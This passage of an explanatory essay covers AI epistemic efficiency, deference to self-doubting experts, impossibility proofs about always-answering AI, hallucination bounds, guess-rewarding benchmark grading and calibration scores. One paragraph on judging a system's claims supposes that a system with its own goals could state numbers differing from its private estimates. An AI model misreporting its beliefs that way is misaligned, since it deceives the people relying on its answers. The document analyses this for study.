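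An agent can still be efficient relative to an observer who shares its ignorance. The mechanic who left software faults off his list is efficient relative to a customer who has never heard of them, but not relative to the engineer who designed the car. Arbital notes that an agent can be efficient relative to humanity only if it can learn a model at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. If people sometimes considered the true possibility when the agent didn't, they would make better predictions. This requirement sets a minimum standard for a realistic state space, which is part of what Dominitz and Manski lack. It can't help with possibilities that neither the agent nor any person has thought of.

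### Experts who doubt themselves

The stronger condition is close to a principle that philosophers call Reflection. Under this principle, when you defer to an expert and learn their probability for a claim, you should adopt it as your own. For example, if the weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, you should too.

Dorst and colleagues explain why this principle fails when an expert is "modest", meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists, Ana and Ben, and you want to defer to the better one but don't know who that is. Ana is 70% sure that she is the better one. You then learn that the better radiologist's opinions are Ana's. Reflection requires you to adopt all of them, including her 70%. But you have learned that she is the better one, so your probability must be 100%. The same contradiction arises however small Ana's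 doubt is.

A popular fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what you have learned. If someone told Ana that she was the better radiologist, she too would be 100% sure of it, and the contradiction would disappear. But this rule also lets you defer to an anti-expert. If Ana and Ben each think there is an 80% chance that the other is better, the better one always favors the wrong answer, yet New Reflection still permits deferring to that person.

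Dorst and colleagues propose a different test. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it based on the expert's probabilities than on your own. The table applies this test to the paper's three main examples, recast as Ana and Ben. You start at 50–50 about which of them is better.

| Ana's probability that Ana is better | Ben's probability that Ana is better | Average you expect from the better one | Would you defer? |
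|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 55% | yes |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | yes |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | no |

Whichever radiologist is better would win an even bet on the question in the rows marked "yes" and would always lose it in the bottom row. Yet only the bottom row meets the weak form of the zero-expected-error condition, because it is the only row where the better radiologist's average figure matches your own 50%. In the other two rows, you should defer to the better radiologist even though you can predict that their figure will be 5 points too high on average.

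Dorst and colleagues also prove which self-doubting experts deserve this trust. Each candidate's opinions must be an average of what that candidate would think on learning that it was the expert and what the other candidates actually think. Your own opinions must be an average of the candidates' opinions. In the case of Ana and Ben, Ana must be at least as confident in herself as Ben is in her, and your probability must lie between theirs. An expert can therefore have a good deal of self-doubt and still be worth deferring to.

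The contradiction arises over a claim about the experts themselves. On a question such as tomorrow's rain, you can often adopt a self-doubting forecaster's number without trouble. But even on such a question, and even with a forecaster who has no self-doubt, deference doesn't require Reflection. Dorst and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common kinds of day:

| Forecast | Outcome |
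|---|---|
| 100% | rain |
| 60% | rain |
| 60% | dry |
| 0% | dry |

When the forecast is 60%, it rains only half the time. Suppose you can take a bet every day that pays $10 if it rains and costs $12 if it doesn't. With no forecast, you would put the chance of rain at 50%, so you decline and earn nothing. If the forecaster decides for you, she bets on the days when she says 100% or 60%, and you earn (10 + 10 − 12) / 4 = $2 a day on average. If you hear her forecasts and treat 60% as 50%, you bet only when she says 100%, and you earn $2.50 a day on average.

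Deferring to her is better than using your own judgement alone, but she isn't efficient relative to you, because your correction is worth 50 cents a day. Efficiency is the stricter standard, since people with good reason to prefer a machine's decisions to their own may still be able to improve the machine's.

### What the observer knows

Efficiency is relative to an observer and a domain, so many unimpressive things have it. A pocket calculator is efficient at multiplication relative to nearly everyone. Efficiency also doesn't rank two systems that both have it. If one thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree and another to within 5, and you can't tell which way either will err, both are efficient relative to you. Comparing their errors would show which is better, but that measures accuracy, not efficiency.

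Making the observer "all of humanity" sets a very high standard, but it creates a problem with private information. You know what you had for breakfast, so you can predict which way a superintelligence will err if nobody has told it and it has to guess. If private information counts, a machine would have to know what every person knows to be efficient relative to everyone. Yudkowsky's comparison with Microsoft shares excludes private information, but the definition of efficiency doesn't. It seems best to add the exclusion, so that an efficient system is one that uses shared information at least as well as any person could.

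Private information matters in practice, though, because experts often notice things that the machine has no data on. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a test for this. Researchers group cases that a chosen class of algorithms can't tell apart, then check whether an expert's predictions still vary with the outcomes within each group.

Suppose no algorithm in the class can distinguish between 100 patients, 30 of whom have a disease. The algorithms can do no better than give each patient a 30% chance of having it. A doctor who has met the patients picks out 20 as probably ill, and 12 of these have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80. The covariance between her picks and the disease is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, while random picks would give about 0. A large enough covariance shows that no algorithm in the class captures everything the doctor knows. Here the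 30% estimate is 30 percentage points too low for the patients she picked and 7.5 points too high for the rest. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), which uses the same kind of test, recommends using the expert's judgement to make predictions within such groups.

The test covers only the chosen algorithms and the data they receive. If the doctor did better because she noticed that a patient was short of breath, a system that received her notes might do as well.

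### Whether superintelligence implies efficiency

A reader commenting on Arbital's article gives a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The reader assumes that an AI won't knowingly be biased, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If a person could predict an error, the AI could too, and would already have corrected it.

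The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, and if a superintelligence's ability to predict its own errors were one of them, people could still find predictable mistakes in its answers. Yudkowsky's definition covers every cognitive domain, so it doesn't allow this exception.

Another reader objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. The reader argued that AI's economic value and danger don't change in kind when a machine becomes better than people in every way. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* agrees that an AI doesn't have to be efficient to think of the tactics that people can think of. Someone replying to the reader also conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than is necessary for an argument. That seems right, because a machine could be very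 useful or very dangerous long before it reaches efficiency, the point at which people have nothing left to add.

### Why nobody can confirm it by looking for errors

One predictable error is enough to show that a system isn't efficient, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose a system's estimates are typically 20% too high or too low, and are also 1% too high on average. To detect that 1% bias with reasonable confidence, an observer would need to compare about 1,600 estimates with their true values, since (2 × 20 / 1)² = 1,600. To detect a similar bias that appears only in some cases, such as estimates for small companies, the observer would need that many estimates from those cases alone.

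She also has to think of the pattern before she can check it. If she checks a hundred patterns at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look real by chance even if the system has no bias.

Economists have a related difficulty with markets. O'Reilly's *Efficiency versus Equilibrium* quotes Eugene Fama as saying that every test of market efficiency is also a test of some theory of what prices should be. If a market fails the test, the theory may be wrong and the market may still be efficient. Similarly, an observer who thinks a machine has overestimated the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide is relying on her own estimate, which may be the wrong one.

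People who assume that a system is efficient may also dismiss evidence that it isn't. A chess player who is convinced that a program is efficient will explain every apparent blunder as a good move whose purpose he can't see. This is sensible for a novice, who can't judge the moves well, but a grandmaster who reasons this way will never discover the program's weak spots.

### Judging a system's claims

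A person who finds an apparent error should therefore consider how often the system is wrong and how reliable her own checking is. Suppose she catches 90% of the system's errors but also objects to 5% of its correct claims. The chance that her objection is right depends heavily on the system:

| Share of the system's claims that are false | Chance that an objection is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 89% |
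| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |

When she disagrees with the most reliable of these systems, she will usually be wrong. But it would be a mistake to ignore her objections, because a claim she objects to is about 15 times as likely to be false as the system's average claim. If a second check takes little effort compared with the harm an error would do, she should make one.

She should also consider whether she knows something the system doesn't. If so, the simplest step is to tell it and see whether its answer changes. A doctor, for example, might mention that the patient has just returned from the tropics. If the system's estimate hardly changes when it should, she has found an error that she can predict in similar cases.

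Efficiency has to be judged separately for each subject. A system can be efficient relative to a person about protein structures, meaning it makes no errors she could predict, and still make predictable errors about her family. Dorst and colleagues make the same point about people, since we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

The definition of epistemic efficiency also concerns a system's private estimates, but people can judge only what it tells them. A system with its own goals may advance those goals better by stating a different number. An instrumentally efficient agent would do this whenever it helped, and its private estimate could still be perfectly efficient.

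## What proofs show about guessing and saying "I don't know"

For some kinds of question, mathematicians can prove that a machine that always answers will sometimes be wrong. The oldest example is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A chatbot that answers every such question must therefore get some wrong, however capable it is.

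In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) regard that conclusion as trivial. They prove that, for some collections of problems, a program can always solve the problems if each has one fixed wording, but no program can always solve them if it has to accept every wording.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

If Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, people will say that Lisa is taller, however someone words the question. Bastounis and colleagues call this consistent reasoning. They define an AI as reasoning consistently if it always answers and, whenever it is correct on one wording of a problem, it is also correct on every equivalent wording. They argue that any AGI must at least try to reason consistently, because a judge could otherwise tell it from a person by rewording a question.

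One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments as quickly as possible. Treatment two always delivers 1/2 per second, while the rate of treatment one varies from problem to problem. If treatment one is faster, the patient should get only treatment one. If it is slower, she should get only treatment two, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any mixture that lasts 2 seconds is correct.

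The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rate. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a sentence describe a number with a program that prints better and better approximations to it. A program that prints 0.5 forever and one that prints 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on both describe one half. But a reader who has seen only finitely many approximations can't tell whether the rate is exactly one half or very slightly different.

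An AI can get every problem in this collection right if each has exactly one wording. Only one problem has a tie, so the AI can store that problem's wording with an answer. For any other wording, it reads approximations of the rate until the rate is clearly above or below one half. If it were given a second wording of the tie, it would read forever without answering.

An AI that accepts every wording and always answers can't do this, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that it will err infinitely often. A simplified argument for the chemotherapy problem shows why. Suppose someone writes a question that contains a copy of the AI's program. The description of the rate prints 0.5 repeatedly while it simulates the AI working on this same question. If the simulated AI eventually answers by mostly recommending treatment one, the description settles on a rate just below one half, which makes treatment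 two correct. Otherwise it settles on a rate just above one half, which makes treatment one correct. The AI is wrong either way, and more computing time doesn't help, because the description keeps printing 0.5 until the simulated AI answers.

### Checking the answers

Bastounis and colleagues prove that a second program used to catch these errors will itself err on infinitely many questions if it always gives a verdict, even if it has a correct solution to compare with.

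Detecting the errors is harder than solving the problems, in the sense that a checker can have a correct solution and still not know whether the AI's answer is wrong. This is because a problem can have several correct solutions. Suppose the AI recommends treatment one, and the checker knows that treatment two is a correct answer. The AI is also right if treatment one works just as fast, but wrong if it is slightly slower, so the checker still has to find out whether the two treatments are tied.

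Random choices don't help either. No checker that tosses coins can give the right verdict with probability above 1/2 on every question in the collection. If one could, a checker without coins could work through the possible tosses until one verdict accounted for more than half of the probability, then give that verdict. It would be right on every question in the collection, which is impossible for a checker without coins.

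Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AGI "cannot be 'almost sure'" and must either know with certainty or have no idea, which goes further than their proof. The probabilities in the proof come from the checker's coin tosses, and the checker has to be right with probability above 1/2 on each question separately, including questions built to defeat it. A checker could fail on those and still be right about 99.9% of the questions people ask, and be well calibrated across them.

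They also prove that an AI can be right without being able to explain why. For some wording of the tied problem, the AI answers correctly, but no AI can prove the answer correct from the standard axioms of mathematics.

### The "I don't know" function

The remedy is to let the AI decline to answer. Bastounis and colleagues describe an AI that takes a question and a time limit. In the chemotherapy example, it reads approximations of the rate until time runs out. If they show that the rate is above or below one half, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with enough time it answers every question that has no tie.

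Such an AI has an "I don't know" function, which equals 1 for questions that the AI answers if it has enough time and 0 for questions on which it says "I don't know" however long it works. The AI can confirm a 1 by answering the question, but it can't always confirm a 0, because it might find an answer with more time. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can compute the whole function for these problems, so the time limit is unavoidable.

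This limits how well any machine, including a superintelligence, can know its own limits. It can know that it doesn't have an answer yet, but not always whether another hour of work would produce one.

### How much the paradox matters

The proof holds only if the AI always answers. People don't always answer, and the usual definitions of AGI and superintelligence don't require a machine to do so. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, since they recommend that AI say "I don't know" because people do. Their standard of trust is harder to accept, because they call an AI trustworthy only if it is never wrong, and even good doctors are sometimes wrong.

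The errors may also be very rare. In the programming language MATLAB, the question that guarantees a failure is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's program, and allowing 12 more characters is enough to produce a trillion different questions of this kind. The question needs to include only the part of the program that does arithmetic, but in a language model that may be the whole network. A network with 600 billion adjustable numbers takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so the question would be far too long for a person to read. The proof doesn't guarantee failures on much shorter questions, but Bastounis and colleagues expect an AGI to fail on those too, and they show chatbots from 2024 making mistakes on short versions of the chemotherapy problem.

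A developer might avoid the problem by limiting the length of questions. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length, so an AGI must accept questions of any length. But finding the last digit only requires scrolling to the end, and a person given a program long enough to fill a library would probably give up.

The error in the chemotherapy example is also harmless, because the two rates are so close that the wrong treatment takes almost exactly as long as the right one. It counts as an error because the definition measures how far the AI's plan is from the best plan, regardless of how much time the patient loses.

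The paradox does affect Yudkowsky's definition, which requires that people can't predict the machine's errors. Once the AI answers a question built around its own program, the person who built the question knows that the answer is wrong and which treatment is right. An AI that always answers therefore can't be efficient relative to people who have its code, though one that can decline to answer avoids this problem.

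### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why chatbots invent birthdays and book titles, which questions built around an AI's own code don't explain. The reason involves only ordinary facts.

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge collection of text. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor should assign some probability to sentences like this, because people write them. But no rule determines what Alexa ate, so almost any such sentence that a model makes up will be false.

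How often this happens depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains a million statements about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them appear only once. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later defined the ultraintelligent machine, published a way to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. The estimate is the share of statements seen exactly once, which here is 20%.

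A model whose probabilities match the source must therefore give about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will be false. With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

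where n is the number of training documents. If n is a million and there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. The model then hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time, minus its miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document has at most one fact, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Errors in real text would probably lead to more mistakes. The equal-likelihood assumption matters more, because it excludes patterns. If someone ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn that and make fewer mistakes. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules. Nor does it imply that a model will invent the titles of articles, since most real titles appear many times in the training text.

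Kalai and Vempala call a model "calibrated" if the statements it produces with a given probability appear at that rate, on average, in the source text. If a system correctly judged how likely every claim was to be true and stated only the claims it was sure of, it would be well calibrated in the usual sense but badly calibrated in theirs, because its output wouldn't resemble the source. They remark that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. That reasoning doesn't apply to a superintelligence with a different goal.

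*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up study, states explicitly that the framework does not define truth separately from the source. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so a superintelligence that made a discovery would count as hallucinating.

### Generating and classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that respond to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". It does this by comparing producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

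The judging test is half valid statements from the training source and half errors chosen at random. To make a base model take the test, they accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and reject the rest. They prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

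Suppose the model misjudges a tenth of the valid statements and a tenth of the errors. Each wrongly accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. The wrongly rejected valid statements make up a tenth of real text. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can fill very little of that tenth, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors. A model that misjudges 10% of statements therefore generates errors nearly 20% of the time.

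Training tends to make δ small, because if a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions.

A person's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. Suppose there are a billion training examples, and 20% of them answer a question that is answered nowhere else in the data. A well-calibrated base model then errs at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method errs at most about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact. To illustrate, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

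Some errors have other causes, and better models can avoid them. A model that looks only at the previous two words can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", so it is wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out counted correctly. But even a superintelligence couldn't work out a stranger's birthday if nothing in the data indicated it. It would have to look it up, ask, or admit that it doesn't know.

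Breadth makes the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Even so, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system could answer only the questions covered by its database and calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be very narrow. The bound applies to base models, which developers usually train further before release. That training can reduce hallucination, and a system that searches for facts can answer questions that its network alone would get wrong.

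### Grading that rewards guessing

Released models still guess, even though developers can train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to rank them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses a random birthday for each of 10,000 strangers will get about 27 right, and it will outrank an otherwise identical model that leaves the answers blank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

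They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

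The table applies the rule to two systems. System A got 70 answers right and 30 wrong. System B got 50 right, got 5 wrong and left 45 blank.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 5 |

The two systems tie at a threshold of about 44%, which is also the share of its blanks that B would have gotten right by guessing. B was right to leave them blank only if the threshold was higher than that.

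Stating the threshold matters because one system can then be best on every test, by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

The rule also penalizes poor self-knowledge. A system that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. If System A knew only that each of its answers had a 70% chance of being right, it would leave all 100 blank at that threshold and score 0. To match B's 35 points, it would need to know which of its answers were reliable.

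Some exams use similar penalties, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. But the rule treats all errors alike, whether a birthday is wrong by a day or a drug dose by a factor of ten. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical in a general test because the harm varies too much between users and applications. The rule also ignores partial expressions of doubt, such as "sometime in autumn".

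They prove that guessing is the best strategy on right-or-wrong tests, but not that these tests are the main reason released models still guess. Developers can train for things that benchmarks don't measure, and users may prefer a confident answer. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Recognizing superintelligence from a program

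Besides scoring a system's answers, one could read its program to decide whether it is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, examines a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general method can decide whether a machine is intelligent.

Suppose a detector could correctly decide whether any given program is superintelligent. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like some known superintelligence. The new program is superintelligent if P stops, and otherwise it never answers anything. Running the detector on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. No program can determine that for every P, so the detector can't exist.

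This is a case of Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. The theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on the output a program gives for each input. No program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property.

Fox objects that intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent. Adding useless steps slows a program down without changing its answers, so two programs can give the same answers while only one is intelligent. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property like that, and Fox concludes that machine intelligence has not been proven undecidable. The same would hold for superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define partly by speed.

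Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a small change to the argument avoids the objection. The new program can run P for only as many steps as the question has characters. If P has stopped by then, the new program prints nonsense. Otherwise it answers as the superintelligence would. It is nearly as fast as the original superintelligence, and it is superintelligent only if P never stops. So a general detector is still impossible if the definition allows a slight delay and covers questions of unlimited length. If the definition covers only questions up to a fixed length, with a fixed time for each, a detector could in principle run the program on all of them and check the answers.

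None of these proofs shows that superintelligence is impossible. The argument even assumes that a superintelligent program exists, because it involves copying one. Fox, following Bostrom, thinks such a machine is almost surely possible if AGI is. People also can't solve the halting problem in general or know the birthdays of strangers, so a machine with the same limits could still far exceed human abilities.

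The argument doesn't rule out testing particular systems either. As Fox stresses, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a pocket calculator is clearly not superintelligent. If a definition requires success in every domain, one clear failure is enough to reject a candidate.

Accepting a candidate takes more evidence, and that evidence is statistical. If a system answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.1%. The test doesn't cover other kinds of questions, such as those someone builds around the system's own code.

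## Tests of what language models know and whether they know when they do not

A test of a language model can count the model's right answers and also record what it did when it didn't have one. Most tests report only the count. The few that report both often rank the same models in a different order.

### A quiz with a penalty for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the largest current test of this kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The company gave 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. It also tried the questions on several models to make sure they were hard enough.

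Each question has one short answer. For example, the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A separate model grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and an admission of uncertainty as no attempt. The models being tested can't search the web or use other tools, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

If a model gets *c* questions right, *p* partly right and *i* wrong, and leaves *a* unanswered, then

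- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Accuracy measures breadth of knowledge. The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the other 10 would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers would be wrong.

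At launch in November 2025, only three models had an index above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and had an index of about −10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right but had the highest index, 4.8. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 16% right and still ranked above GPT-5, because it usually declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

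### Models whose order reverses

Later models have scored much higher, but the two measures do not always rank the same model first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after launch with an index of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but only third on the index. In August, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both.

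The latest results, from October 2026, are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Some entries in the table are calculated from the published figures, so they may be off by a few points.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
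| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 54% | 41% | 13 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

The last two rows closely resemble systems A and B, the guesser and the abstainer. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions in 100 right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about 17 more wrong. They would tie if they lost a little over half a point for each error. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does more harm than that.

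With 3,000 questions, an eight-point gap on the index is too large to be luck, but smaller gaps are less reliable. In the September 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, which used the older question set, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 44, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and an index of 43. That is also a reversal, but a different choice of 6,000 questions could easily have undone it. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 came second on the index with 48. In a slightly different setting, it had the third-highest accuracy, at 66%.

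Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at one point and admit that this is severe. With a half-point penalty, a model that answered every question and got half right would score 25 instead of 0. Artificial Analysis now uses a different rule when it includes the test in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100 and a low hallucination rate up to 5. Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. A model that declined every question would earn 5.

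### Asking a model whether it knows

Penalizing errors reveals a model's limits indirectly, through the questions it declines to answer. Researchers can also ask the model directly whether it knows the answer, as Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2022. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* is an early study that much later work builds on. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models today.

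"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested models on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability they assigned to each option. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format. The paper then tested whether models could write their own answers and judge whether those answers were true. They did this fairly well, and did better when they first saw several other answers they had produced to the same question.

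In the last experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing an answer. This ability partly carried over to new subjects, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there. The predicted chance of being right rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer or gave a hint for a mathematics problem.

The word "mostly" in the title is fair, but the good results came largely from probabilities inside the model, which ordinary users never see. Later work confirmed that base models can be well calibrated and found that the training developers add before release can undo this. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of a standard exam before and after that training, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

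*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 released models, the newest from August 2025, on 15 abilities. One task tests whether models know the limits of their knowledge by asking them directly. It uses 453 multiple-choice questions, 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The model first answers a question. It then sees the question again in a separate dialogue, so it can't base its judgement on its earlier answer, and says yes or no to whether it can answer correctly.

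The score is the share of cases in which the model said yes and was right, or said no and was wrong. The models scored between 24% and 66% on what appears to be this task alone. Choosing yes or no by coin toss would score 50% on average, and 13 of the 18 models scored lower. Li and colleagues give a much lower figure for random responses, about 20%, which makes the models look better than they are.

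The score also mixes breadth with awareness of limits. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly scores 20% if it always says yes and 80% if it always says no, though neither habit involves any self-knowledge. If it always says yes, its score equals its accuracy, so it will appear more self-aware whenever it learns more facts.

Li and colleagues also gave a shorter version of the whole test to 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. Overall, the best model scored 66.8, about the same as the engineers at 66.7, and the median model scored 57.9. The models were weakest in metacognition and self-awareness. Even the lowest-scoring group of people was 18% ahead of the median model in metacognition and 51% ahead in self-awareness.

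Both gaps are imperfect measures of awareness of limits. The human self-awareness score includes a perfect mark for recognising one's own writing, which Li and colleagues assigned to everyone because three people found the task easy in a pilot. The metacognition score includes a questionnaire on which subjects rate their own habits, such as recognising and accepting their limitations. High ratings count as good metacognition, but an overconfident subject would also give itself high ratings.

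The overall results support one of the paper's main claims, that general ability is a poor guide to the abilities it tests. The models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had nearly identical ratings from users who compared chatbots, but their total scores on the paper's measure differed by about 24.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. They then grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The calibration error is the root mean square of the differences between the two, which gives extra weight to large differences.

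OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%. GPT-5, from 2025, got 25.3% right and had a calibration error of 50%. More than half of that drop in error may have come from knowing more answers, rather than from being better at judging which answers were right.

If the gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same at every level of confidence, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 92% (2.7 + 89) and GPT-5's was about 75% (25.3 + 50). The error fell by 39 points, about 23 from higher accuracy and about 16 from lower confidence. A model that always reported 92% confidence could reach an error of 32% by getting 60% of the questions right.

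Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the best models' accuracy on the exam rose by 30 percentage points in a single year. The 2025 calibration errors therefore don't show how well calibrated the models of late 2026 are, and newer scores often leave calibration out. Artificial Analysis, for example, now uses a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam and grades only whether the answers are right.

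### The Brier score

A system can also have no calibration error and still be useless, like the forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, avoids this problem. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better.

The score rewards honesty. If a system believes that a claim has a probability *q* of being true but states *p*, it expects a penalty of

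*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*, and the second doesn't depend on what the system states, so exaggerating or understating its confidence makes its expected score worse.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

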